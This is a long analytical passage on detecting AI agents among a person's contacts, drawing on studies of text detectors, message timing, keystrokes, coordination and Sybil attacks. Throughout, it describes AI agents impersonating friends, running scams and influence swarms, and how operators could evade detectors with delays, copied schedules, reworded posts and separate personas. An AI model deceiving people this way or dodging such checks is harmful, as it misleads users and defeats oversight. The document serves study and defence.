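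- Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, released labelled transcripts of live group chats between schoolchildren and AI doubles that imitated them. But the chats were rounds of a game that lasted 100 seconds each, and everyone knew that agents were present.
- White and colleagues used 411 conversations with suspected scammers on WhatsApp, Bluesky and Truth Social. The labels show which account wrote each message, not whether a person or a model was behind it.
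- The researchers behind *Victim as a Service* (2025) had an AI "victim" hold long conversations with more than 500 scammer accounts. Here the victim is known to be a model, but the scammers could be people, agents or both.

The schoolchildren got better at finding the doubles with practice, even though the doubles became more personalised. Over time, they relied less on how a message sounded and more on what they knew about each other. A text detector lacks this knowledge unless someone supplies it.

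### Real people who write with AI help

An AI-text detector analyses the wording of a message, but the person with 100 contacts wants to know who is sending it. When a real friend has ChatGPT polish a message, then approves and sends it, the text is AI-edited but the sender is still the friend. The fox8 search had a similar problem, since about three-quarters of the accounts that posted ChatGPT's stock phrase probably belonged to people.

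Even a perfect detector of AI text can't establish how many of a user's contacts are real, because real people also write with AI help. Suppose all 100 contacts are real and 26 of them use AI to write, which is the share in Match's survey of US singles and may be too high for friends and colleagues. The detector would flag those 26 people, all of them false alarms. If 80 of the contacts were agents and the same share of the other 20 used AI, it would flag the 80 agents and about five people.

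Text that a model has only lightly edited may be harder to detect than text it wrote itself. A classifier built by Modarres and colleagues identified the model behind 95% of texts that gave advice or argued a point, but only 36% of texts that a model had rewritten. A rewritten message keeps much of what the person wrote, which leaves the model fewer choices. The classifier was tested on telling models apart, not on telling models from people, so the result only suggests that polished messages would often escape a detector. An agent that rewrote a real friend's old messages might escape for the same reason.

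People who write in a second language are at particular risk of being mistaken for AI. Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often than others, and cite *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* by Liang and colleagues (2023). In that study, seven detectors on average flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers as AI-generated. This was probably because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably.

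Jiang and colleagues (2024) replied in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, testing detectors they had built for essays from a large graduate admissions test. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers, so the bias is not inevitable. But the researchers had trained the detectors on the same kind of essays they would judge, including many by non-native writers, and no comparable collection of private messages seems to exist. Both studies also used essays, which are much longer and more formal than chat.

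Dawkins and colleagues point out that non-native speakers also have more reason to ask a model for help. A detector could therefore flag them for their own plain sentences or for the model's fluent ones. Detectors also work better in some languages than in others. Trokhymovych and colleagues' best single-message detector had an AUC of 0.98 in English but only 0.73 in Chinese. They advise against banning accounts automatically based on such scores and want a person to review each case. Someone checking their own contacts can do part of that review better than a platform can, because they may know that a cousin has always written stiff English or that a colleague runs every email through ChatGPT.

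## Can the timing of messages give an agent away?

Even when a message is too short for a text detector to work, the platform can see when it arrived, including when the message is encrypted. *Development and evaluation of Dona, a privacy-preserving donation platform for messaging data* (Hakobyan, Hillmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for studying records of message times. People export their chats from WhatsApp, Facebook or Instagram, and the tool removes nearly everything except the time and length of each message before the data leave their device. The person with 100 contacts could use the same records to look for agents.

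### How people time their messages

In the simplest model of messaging, a person is equally likely to send a new message at every moment. If the person sends ρ messages an hour on average, the gaps between messages follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a gap lasts longer than t hours is e^(−ρt). At one message an hour, only about one gap in 22,000 would exceed ten hours.

Real people go quiet for hours every night. Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, studied several thousand email users and described bursts of messages separated by long silences. The gaps had a heavy tail, meaning very long ones were far more common than if messages were sent at random at a constant average rate. They roughly followed a power law, in which the probability of a gap of length τ is proportional to τ^(−α). For text messages, *Heavy-tailed statistics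 in short-message communication* (2008) put α between 1.5 and 2.1, depending on the user. If α is 2, gaps of more than ten hours are a tenth as common as gaps of more than one hour. At a constant average rate of one message an hour, they would be about 1/8,000 as common.

Barabási attributed the pattern to people dealing with their most urgent tasks first, so that they answer some messages at once and leave others waiting. *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2009) offered a simpler account. In its model, a weekly timetable determines when someone is likely to sit down to email, and each session produces several messages in quick succession. Statistical tests on 394 university email accounts rejected a power law for 344 of them and this model for only one. If this model is right, an operator can reproduce the gaps between a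 person's messages fairly well by following a weekly timetable and sending messages in bursts.

Not everyone fits the pattern. *Multidimensional Human Dynamics in Mobile Phone Communications* found that an exponential distribution described 13% of users in one set of phone records, and 23% in another, better than a power law did. A detector that treated exponentially distributed gaps as a sign of automation would wrongly flag many of these people.

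Reply times vary just as widely. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015) studied two million Yahoo Mail users in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*. Half of all replies came within 47 minutes, and the most common delay was two minutes. Replies were slower at night and at weekends, and reply times rose with the length of the reply up to about 200 words. Chat replies are faster. *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025) found that about 60% of 12.7 million replies in Korean messaging data arrived within the same minute, so a quick reply is not suspicious.

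### Detectors that use only timestamps

*RSC* (Costa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015) describes a bot detector based on these regularities. RSC stands for Rest-Sleep-and-Comment, a model that switches between an active state with short gaps between posts, a resting state with longer gaps, and a nightly sleep. In the model, a long gap is more likely after another long gap, as the researchers had observed among real Twitter and Reddit users. The detector uses the model to generate as many artificial posts as the account has made, then compares their gaps with the account's and treats a large difference as a sign of a bot.

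On Twitter, the detector found more than 70% of the bots, and over 94% of the accounts it flagged were bots. On Reddit, it found only about 47% of the bots, though 96% of the accounts it flagged were bots. The researchers had labelled just 64 Twitter bots and 37 Reddit bots by hand and used half of them for training, so the Reddit result depends on about 18 accounts. The full collections averaged roughly 2,400 timestamps per Twitter user and 940 per Reddit user, and a close friend might take months to supply that many.

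DeBot looks for bots by comparing when different accounts act. According to *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System* (Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, 2017), it collects tweets on popular topics, picks out accounts that seem to act at the same moments, watches them for a few hours and reports those whose activity remains highly correlated. By February 2017, it had reported more than 710,000 bots. In one sample, Twitter suspended about 45% of the reported accounts within 12 weeks, and another detector, Bot or Not?, flagged 59%. Neither figure measures DeBot's accuracy, since both Twitter and Bot or Not? miss bots.

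DeBot needs at least two accounts, so it can't be used on a single contact. Chavoshi and colleagues also tried an older test that needs only one account. It checks whether the minute and the second at which an account posts are statistically independent, as they should be for a person but may not be for a program on a timer. This test flagged 76% of the bots in the sample, but a random delay of a few minutes would defeat it. *Temporal Patterns in Bot Activities* (2017) concedes that operators can also easily avoid the synchrony DeBot detects.

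### How language-model agents keep time

Much of the recent evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to read the forum and decide whether to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used this "heartbeat" to separate agents that acted on their own from those whose owners told them when to post.

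Li measures timing by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. It is 0 for perfectly regular posts and about 1 for posts made at random at a constant average rate. Of 9,838 accounts, Li interpreted the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by humans. Li could check this interpretation because Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's interpretation, although it may show only that these accounts had attentive owners.

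The measure is unreliable for accounts with few posts. Li included accounts with as few as five, which leaves four gaps between posts. With so few gaps, an account that posted at random times would score below 0.5 by chance between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on how one calculates the standard deviation. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) describes the same problem with a closely related measure.

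Irregular timing doesn't show that a person is involved. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the posts and comments of 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found irregular gaps for 99 of them. Their typical gaps were under four minutes, and often under one, for thousands of actions. No person could keep that up, so their speed showed that they were automated. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a site where AI agents hire people for tasks and found that the busiest account connected through agent software posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds.

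Agents don't necessarily work around the clock. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the 20 most active agents on Moltbook were all more active at some hours than others. Several posted mostly within two to six hours of the day. These agents had no reason to hide that they were machines, so an agent posing as a friend would probably be harder to spot.

### What a private chat reveals

Both the user and the platform can measure how long a contact takes to reply. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 5.2 million chatbot replies with no artificial delay. The median reply took six seconds, and 95% arrived within 43 seconds. Replies twice as long took about 50% longer. People also take longer to write longer replies, so the main difference is speed. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs two and a half minutes for 100 words. If a contact answers an unexpected question with 100 fitting words after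 ten seconds, that is strong evidence that nobody typed the answer, though a real friend could have pasted it from a chatbot.

An operator can hide this speed by adding a pause. Random pauses may weaken the link between delay and length, but that is much harder to notice than the speed. A test would need about 85 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3. The absence of a correlation would also be weak evidence of an agent, because real people are often busy with something else when a message arrives.

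The "typing…" notice in many chat apps adds a little evidence. A long message that appears without it may have been pasted or sent by a program. A poor connection can also hide the notice, so it takes several such messages to rule that out. Some apps let software switch the notice on, so its presence doesn't show that a person is typing.

The hours when a contact is active can be more telling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contact claims to live in the user's town and work in an office, and that a real person like that starts 2% of their conversations between midnight and six in the morning. An agent equally active at all hours would start 25% of its conversations then, because those hours are a quarter of the day. The user checks the last 20 conversations the contact started and becomes suspicious if at least three began during those hours. This test would catch the agent 91% of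 the time and wrongly flag the real person 0.7% of the time.

The user has to count conversations rather than messages, since a contact can send a dozen messages in one sleepless night. They should also leave out conversations they started themselves, because a contact who only replies will seem to be active at the same hours as the user. To test such a contact, the user could write at three in the morning on several nights and see whether an answer comes within minutes. A platform can judge better because it can see when the account writes to everyone else.

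The same test would flag a night nurse 96% of the time if she started 30% of her conversations at night. Looking for a regular quiet stretch at any hour would clear both her and a cousin in Australia, but it takes more conversations. People on rotating shifts, parents of newborns and frequent travellers may have no regular quiet stretch. Scheduled messages cause the opposite error, since a real person can write an email at midnight and have it sent at nine every Monday.

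### Keystrokes and mouse movements

A website can record much finer timing than a chat partner can. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a site that logged every key press, scroll and mouse movement. Seven AI agents that operate a web browser and 56 students used it to book a flight, shop and reply in a forum. The agents entered text in very different ways:

| Agent | How it entered text | Average gap between keys |
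|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted it with a keyboard shortcut | – |
| Atlas, Comet | Pasted it through software | – |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled in the whole field at once, but typed when told to | Under 1 ms |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 ms |
| Skyvern | Typed up to 20 characters and filled in the rest at once | 9.5 ms |

The students typed much more slowly and less evenly than the agents, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. The agents also scrolled in jumps, and some moved the mouse pointer to its target without crossing the page in between. A classifier trained on such behaviour achieved an F1 score of 0.9994, whereas Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

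That score comes from testing the classifier on the same seven agents it was trained on. The researchers acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of six web agents, found that the timing of their requests depended more on the design of the surrounding software than on the type of agent, and might change with the task or website. Simple checks for fast or regular typing are also weak because attackers can slow the typing or vary the gaps between keystrokes, as *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026) notes.

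Keystroke timing in a single typed message may be enough to give away one of today's browser agents, since even a short sentence contains dozens of key presses. But only the platform or the app on the sender's device can record that timing. The recipient, who receives the finished message, can't. An agent that sends messages through a programming interface, as most chatbots do, doesn't use a keyboard, so the platform would have to look at how the account connects. That may not identify an agent, since some real people use automated tools too.

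### When delays come from human records

On their own, language models are poor at choosing when to send messages. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) describes a simulated email network whose agents replied too readily. When the software woke all of them at fixed intervals, they sent far too many messages. Letting each agent decide when to check its mail next reduced the excess but didn't produce a realistic daily rhythm. The rhythm became more realistic when the researchers drew the agents' hours from records of real people.

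An agent can remove the simplest timing signals by giving its reply delays and active hours the same overall distribution as a person's. The agent that Gressel and colleagues tested on WhatsApp already delayed its replies and went offline at night.

An agent imitating a particular person has to match that person's daily rhythm. Aledavood, López and colleagues (2015), in *Daily Rhythms in Mobile Telephone Communication*, followed the outgoing calls of 24 young people for 18 months, during which they left school and many of their friendships changed. Each person kept a recognisable daily pattern. On average, a person's pattern was closer to their own pattern from six months earlier than to 87% of the other participants' patterns. A sudden change in a contact's pattern could therefore raise suspicion of impersonation, but the method is too crude to identify anyone. It also used about 1,000 calls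 per person in each six-month period, and an operator who has stolen an account's archive can copy the person's usual hours from it.

Message times that fit the rest of a claimed life are harder to fake. A contact who claims to teach in Madrid should rarely chat during lessons, should keep Spanish hours and holidays, and should fall silent on a flight to Mexico. Reply delays copied from a real person won't fit this pattern, because they come from someone else's days. The operator must have the agent plan a schedule, keep to it for months and adjust it when something happens in Madrid, such as a power cut that takes down the phone network. A language model can probably manage much of that, but every extra detail takes effort and creates another chance of a contradiction. The user needs only one clear contradiction, but finding one may take months. A message at an odd time is weak evidence,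 since a real teacher who is bored may well text during an exam.

Delegated contacts, where an agent writes for a real friend, are harder to detect from timing because the friend's schedule is real and the agent may have access to it. The best timing evidence comes from meeting the friend in person. If the friend's account sends a detailed reply to a new question while the friend is sitting across the table and not typing, an agent or another person wrote it.

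## Are many false contacts easier to detect than one?

Tests of a single contact's writing or timing often give weak results. But if AI agents have replaced half of someone's contacts, that person can collect dozens of weak results, which together may be far more informative than any one alone.

### Counting flags in a circle of 50

Suppose a test flags 60% of agents and wrongly flags 10% of real people. If 1% of accounts are agents, only 5.7% of flagged accounts are agents, so anyone who confronted a friend over one flag would very likely be wrong.

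Suppose someone runs the test on 50 contacts. If all 50 are people, it flags five on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If 25 are agents, it flags 15 agents and 2.5 people on average, or 17.5 contacts. The person could treat 12 or more flags as a warning. If the test's errors are independent, only about one in 300 groups made up entirely of people would reach that threshold, compared with about 98% of groups in which half the contacts are agents.

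Each flag also means more in a half-replaced circle, where 15 of every 17.5 flags, or 86%, are correct.

Counting flags doesn't help much when only a few contacts are agents. Five agents among 50 contacts raise the expected number of flags from 5 to 7.5, and the count would reach 12 only about 5% of the time.

Counting suspicious contacts also discards information about how suspicious each one is. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) describes a method that uses this information to find a few human-edited sentences in an AI-written document. It tests each sentence separately, then combines the results with a statistic called Higher Criticism, which is sensitive to a few very unusual results among many ordinary ones. The same statistic might reveal five agents among 50 contacts if their scores were extreme enough. The researchers decided what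 was unusual by comparing each sentence with others that the same model had written for similar articles. Someone testing contacts would need an equivalent sample from real friends.

### Why errors cluster among friends

All of these figures assume that the test's errors are independent from one contact to the next. Suppose instead that all 50 contacts are real but use AI to polish their messages, and that this raises the false positive rate from 10% to 35%. The test then flags 17.5 of them on average, the same number as in the half-replaced circle.

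| Circle of 50 contacts | False positive rate | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 10% | 5 |
| 25 people and 25 agents | 10% | 17.5 |
| 50 people who write with AI help | 35% | 17.5 |
| 25 people who write with AI help and 25 agents | 35% | 23.75 |

Such a jump is realistic. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model improve the prose of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none of the originals but 64% and 38% of the improved versions, respectively. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), GLTR, one of the detectors inside TRACE-Bot, flagged 6.8% of purely human texts and 41% of texts to which GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" changes. The rates may differ for chat messages, which are shorter and less formal.

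Friends can share a profession as well as their use of AI. Pangram flagged 2% of chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of these flags may have been correct, but Karr and colleagues also found that long and academic words tended to raise the scores. A theologian with many theologian friends could therefore get more false alarms than a chemist.

A writer's native language can matter even more. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. If similar rates applied to messages, a migrant whose friends all learned English as adults might get 50 false flags from one detector and none from another.

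Friends also tend to write alike. The Association for Psychological Science's *Linguistic Similarities Build Friendships and Echo Chambers* describes research by Balazs Kovacs and Adam Kleinbaum, who found that people with similar writing styles are more likely to become friends, and that friends' styles then grow more similar. *Overcoming Language Variation in Sentiment Analysis with Social Attention* (2015) found that when software misclassified the mood of one user's tweets, it was more likely to misclassify the tweets of people connected to that user. AI-text detectors' errors probably cluster in the same way.

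Even a weak correlation between errors can make the count unreliable. If the errors for any two friends have a correlation of 0.1, the variance for 50 friends is 5.9 times as large as with independent errors (1 + 49 × 0.1), and the standard deviation rises from 2.1 to 5.2 flags. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated errors, more than one in ten all-human circles would then reach 12 flags, rather than one in 300.

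### Choosing a comparison group

To correct for clustered errors, the person should compare their contacts with real people who have a similar language background, age, occupation and use of AI, rather than with average users. In the example, such a group would have a false positive rate of 35%, so 17.5 flags would not be suspicious.

Messages that the same friends sent before ChatGPT existed would be a poor substitute, because the friends had no such AI help then. The person would estimate a false positive rate of 10% from them and wrongly conclude that half the circle had been replaced.

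The comparison group should also write with similar care, because even human editing changes detectors' results. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after a professional editor revised them, so the author and content stayed the same. The editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 20% to 27%.

The person could start with friends they regularly meet face to face, since they can ask those friends how they write their messages. But ten friends would give only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If three of them were flagged, that would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Friends who live nearby may also write differently from friends abroad. A platform could use a much larger group if it knew that thousands of similar accounts belonged to real people.

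Even a perfect comparison group can't restore the test's original power. If everyone in the circle writes with AI help, replacing half of them with agents raises the expected count from 17.5 to 23.75. This is an increase of 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 5.9 when nobody writes with AI help.

### Screening millions of people

Suppose a platform tests ten million users with 50 contacts each, and for only 100 of these users, half the contacts are AI agents. If the test's errors are independent, an alarm that goes off when at least 12 contacts are flagged would find about 98 of the 100 victims, but it would also go off for about 32,000 people whose contacts are all real.

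If the platform raised the threshold to 18 flags, it would find about half of the victims, with only about eight false alarms. But this depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1, about 3% of all-human circles would reach 18 flags, causing around 300,000 false alarms.

The same base rate applies to someone who tests their own circle out of curiosity. If only one user in 100,000 is a victim, an alarm raised at 12 flags is almost certainly false, even if the errors are independent. The alarm deserves more attention if the person already had a reason for suspicion, such as 30 contacts who always find an excuse not to meet.

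### How coordination detection works

Coordination detection compares accounts with each other to see whether they are too alike to be independent. DeBot, which looks for accounts that act at the same moments, is one example. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method:

1. The investigator chooses a kind of behaviour that independent users would seldom share, such as posting the same images or using the same hashtags in the same order.
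2. A program links each account to the images or hashtags it used. It can give popular ones less weight, because many unrelated people mention the same celebrity.
3. The program then links accounts that have an unusual amount in common and can discard the weaker links.
4. The investigator looks for groups of linked accounts and inspects them by hand.

Behaviour that looks innocent in one account can reveal coordination in a group. Anyone may change their username, but Pacheco and colleagues found 23 Twitter accounts that had taken the same name within five days. In another group, six accounts took turns using seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect money from both sides. The groups they studied included people as well as likely bots, so coordination doesn't prove that the accounts are automated.

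The method can find very large groups when the operators are careless. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts in a study of Chinese-language activity on the Japanese-language part of X. Most of the activity was commercial, and X had already suspended 96.8% of the accounts. The paper describes their automation as crude, so these numbers are weak evidence that the method would catch an operator who has a language model write a different message for every victim.

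Coordination detection works best on invented or impersonated contacts that a single party runs. If 80 friends each let their own AI assistant write for them, they have no common operator, although their messages may sound alike if they use the same product.

### AI-written campaigns on Telegram

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested coordination detection against campaigns written by a language model. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran, then added false channels to a copy of the data rather than to Telegram itself. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 false channels. Every false channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with one or four posts promoting a made-up story. Because the researchers had planted the campaigns,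 they knew which channels a detector should find.

The table shows each detector's AUC for ranking campaign channels above real ones, where guessing would give 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy the story | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
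| Shared words | Reworded story with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Story without distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four story posts a day | 1.00 | One vague story post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

A detector that looked for shared links was also perfect when the posts contained a link but useless otherwise. An operator can therefore defeat three of the detectors with almost no effort by having the model reword each post, spreading the posts out, and leaving out the links.

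Comparing meaning worked better because rewording a story doesn't change what it is about. The detector converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then counts how often two channels publish posts with similar meanings within six hours of each other. It found campaigns even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It also adjusts for the number of posts, because large news channels that cover the same events publish many similar ones.

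The quiet campaigns show why a high AUC can be misleading. For reworded stories, the detector had an AUC of 0.94, but only 10% of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the campaign. For stories that each channel told in its own voice, the figures were 0.87 and 3%. The detector ranked the false channels above most real ones, but below the real channels that most resembled each other.

The detector's errors were also concentrated in certain groups of channels. To find 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign with individual voices, it had to flag 16.6% of real channels. It flagged 29% of channels that collect reports from public sources and 27% of Iran-aligned channels, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels. Some groups were small, so these rates are rough. Channels that relayed the same sources were the most likely to be wrongly flagged. Friends who pass on the same news might look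 coordinated in a similar way.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, where a language model ran most of the ordinary channels. The meaning detector's AUC there was only 0.57 to 0.61. The ordinary channels' typical coordination score was about 40 times that of real Telegram channels, because they all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model. The false channels also published more cover posts than before, which may explain part of the drop in AUC. Real people who write with AI help could likewise make the agents around them harder to detect.

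In the simulation, some ordinary channels repeated a campaign's story after seeing it, and the detector mistook several of them for members of the campaign. A detector could likewise suspect a real friend who believed and repeated something an agent had said.

These results may not apply to private contacts, because the study covered only public broadcast channels. An agent posing as a friend may have no story to promote, so it could be even harder to find than the quiet campaigns. But someone checking their own contacts may have years of messages to compare, while the detectors had two weeks of posts.

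### Do the contacts sound like the same model?

White and colleagues ran the test closest to private chats. Besides identifying the model behind an agent, they trained a program to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions. The instructions used in the test were not in the program's training data. They report an AUC of 0.77 with one conversation from each agent, 0.83 with five and 0.94 with 50.

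The program also worked when judging whether two conversations with suspected scammers involved the same account. Its AUC was 0.81 after the researchers removed messages that appeared in both conversations. In a separate test, having another model reword every reply lowered the AUC by 0.10, but the AUC was still 0.94 with ten pairs of conversations.

A circle of 50 contacts contains 1,225 pairs. At one setting, the program linked 37% of pairs from the same agent and wrongly linked 9.5% of pairs from different agents. If 25 of the contacts shared the same instructions, it would link about 110 of the 300 pairs among them, compared with about 29 if they were all different. A group with that many links might stand out, but nobody seems to have tried the program on a mixture of agents and real friends.

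An operator can make detection harder by giving each contact its own persona, because the program treats different instructions as different agents. The contacts might still share the underlying model's writing patterns. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could sometimes recognise a model from the first few words or word fragments of a text.

The person could look for such habits by asking every contact the same open question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, putting each question to each model 50 times. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means practically identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

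Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study had no human answers for comparison. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas exceeded a similarity of 0.8 because they answered the same question. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. When Schaeffer and colleagues put the time question to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers still included a river.

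At that rate, 25 agents would give about 20 river metaphors. A river is a common metaphor, so to interpret this number, the person would need to know how many real friends would also choose it. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did compare models with people on standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers were much more alike than people's. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that suitable instructions make models' answers more varied, so an operator could weaken this test as well.

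### Do the contacts agree too often?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat from groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember past events and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. Such a swarm could make it seem that many independent people hold the same view. The researchers want platforms to watch continuously for coordination that would be unlikely among independent users. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes the aim as detecting "statistically unlikely consensus".

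Agents with a shared goal do tend to write similar posts. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network in which ten of 50 agents promoted a political candidate. The posts of these ten had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 among ordinary agents. The ten also became friendlier to each other once they knew who their teammates were. But they all had to promote the same candidate and hashtag, which probably explains much of the similarity, whereas 80 agents posing as a person's friends could each talk about something different.

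An operator who wanted to change the person's mind would need the agents to favor the same side. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes simulations in which adding 80 opposing agents raised the share of negative views by 12.5% in a discussion of abortion and 33.2% in one about capitalism. Individual messages looked natural, and the influence was visible only in the overall shift of opinion. To notice it, the person would have to compare what their contacts say on the same topic.

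But real friends don't act independently either. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes, viral trends and a shared identity can make people act alike without manipulation. It is hardly suspicious if 45 of a trade unionist's 50 friends support a strike. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that swarms are hard to distinguish from genuine grassroots movements, and that an operator could train agents to imitate such movements.

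A better test would use a question that friends have no reason to agree on. Suppose the person sends all 50 contacts pictures of two sofas and asks which to buy. If people usually split evenly, about 25 would choose each sofa, and 40 votes for one would be more than four standard deviations from that. The person should first ask some strangers, in case most people prefer the same sofa. Friends may also share a taste in furniture, so even a lopsided vote would only be a reason to look further.

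### Does one contact know what another was told?

Agents run by the same operator may share what they learn about their victim. The person can check for this by telling one contact a harmless invented detail and seeing whether another contact knows it. Intelligence agencies use a similar trick, the canary trap, to trace leaks by giving each suspect a slightly different version of a document.

For example, the person could tell one contact about a holiday in Ljubljana, then ask the others to guess the destination. If 2% of people would guess Ljubljana by chance, one correct guess among 49 contacts is to be expected. The person could then tell the first contact another invented detail that 2% of people would guess, and ask only the contact who had guessed correctly. A second correct answer would be much harder to explain by chance.

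Friends also gossip, so the person should use contacts who seem to have no way of knowing each other. Even then, a leak shows only that information passed between the two accounts. A human scammer could be running both, or someone could have broken into the person's own account and read the messages.

If no information leaks between contacts, they may still be agents, because an operator can give each one a separate memory. Separate memories also protect agents that work for different operators, including those that write on behalf of real friends. But they make it harder for agents to keep their stories consistent. If two contacts claim to have been at the same party, the person can ask each one separately who drove home.

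## What can no detector find?

An operator can beat many tests for AI agents with extra effort, such as giving each agent a separate memory, and an investigator can respond with a better test. But some limits hold no matter how good the test is. Each depends on assumptions about what the investigator can observe. Where those assumptions fail, hiding the agents is still possible but takes a lot of effort.

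### Can anyone tell that two accounts belong to two parties?

Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that it is practically impossible for a computer in a large system to be sure that separate names belong to separate parties, unless a trusted authority vouches for the names. Someone who sees 100 names among their online contacts is in a similar position.

The argument deliberately assumes conditions that favor detection. Participants broadcast messages to each other, and every message from an honest participant reaches all the others within a fixed time. They can encrypt and sign messages, and nobody has enough computing power to break the cryptography. But they know each other only through these messages. Douceur excludes direct cables between participants because a cable would show that a distinct party is at the other end.

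Without an authority, a participant can test a name directly or rely on other names it has already accepted. A direct test has to be a task that one party could not manage under two names at once, such as solving two hard puzzles in a short time. Douceur proves four limits on such checks:

- A party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass under ten names.
- If the tests take place one after another, a single party can pass under any number of names by reusing the same resources.
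- If a participant accepts every name that, say, three accepted names vouch for, three dishonest parties can introduce any number of false names.
- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even a weak party can gain extra names. With 100 honest participants and five vouchers required, it could obtain 20 names by convincing a different group of five each time.

Suppose the user asks each of 100 contacts a different question and wants the answers within a minute. One human scammer with 80 accounts would fail this test, though they could pass if the user spread the questions over a week. A server can run 80 conversations at once, so language models have weakened any test that relies on the limits of human attention.

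Douceur's result allows participants to tell whether names belong to different parties if they all have nearly the same resources, test every name at the same moment, and require more participants to vouch for a name than there are dishonest parties. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. Tests that require resources make each false name more expensive, but they don't keep out an operator who is willing to spend the money. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which classified 90 papers, found no general solution, and the most common proposal was a test of resources. SybilLimit doesn't contradict Douceur, because it assumes that false names have few links to real people, and even then it only limits the number of false names.

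The argument applies best to invented contacts, whom the user knows only through messages. It also concerns whether accounts belong to separate parties, not whether people write the messages. Eighty friends who each had their own AI assistant write their messages would pass even a perfect version of Douceur's test.

### What if no friendships change?

Alvisi and colleagues describe a "perfect attack" on methods that use only the social graph. Some existing accounts become fakes, but every link stays the same. The graph data are therefore identical before and after the attack, so no such method, however improved, can detect the change.

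Delegation is a perfect attack in this sense. Stealing an account is too, until the thief adds or drops friends. Copying someone's profile is not, because the copy needs new links.

The attack is undetectable only if the detector looks at nothing but the links. A platform may also know that an account has a new password, logs in from a new device or has started to connect through software for bots. If the graph records how often two people write to each other, the operator has to keep those frequencies steady too. Stealing 80 accounts takes work, though an agent acting on a friend's behalf doesn't need a stolen account.

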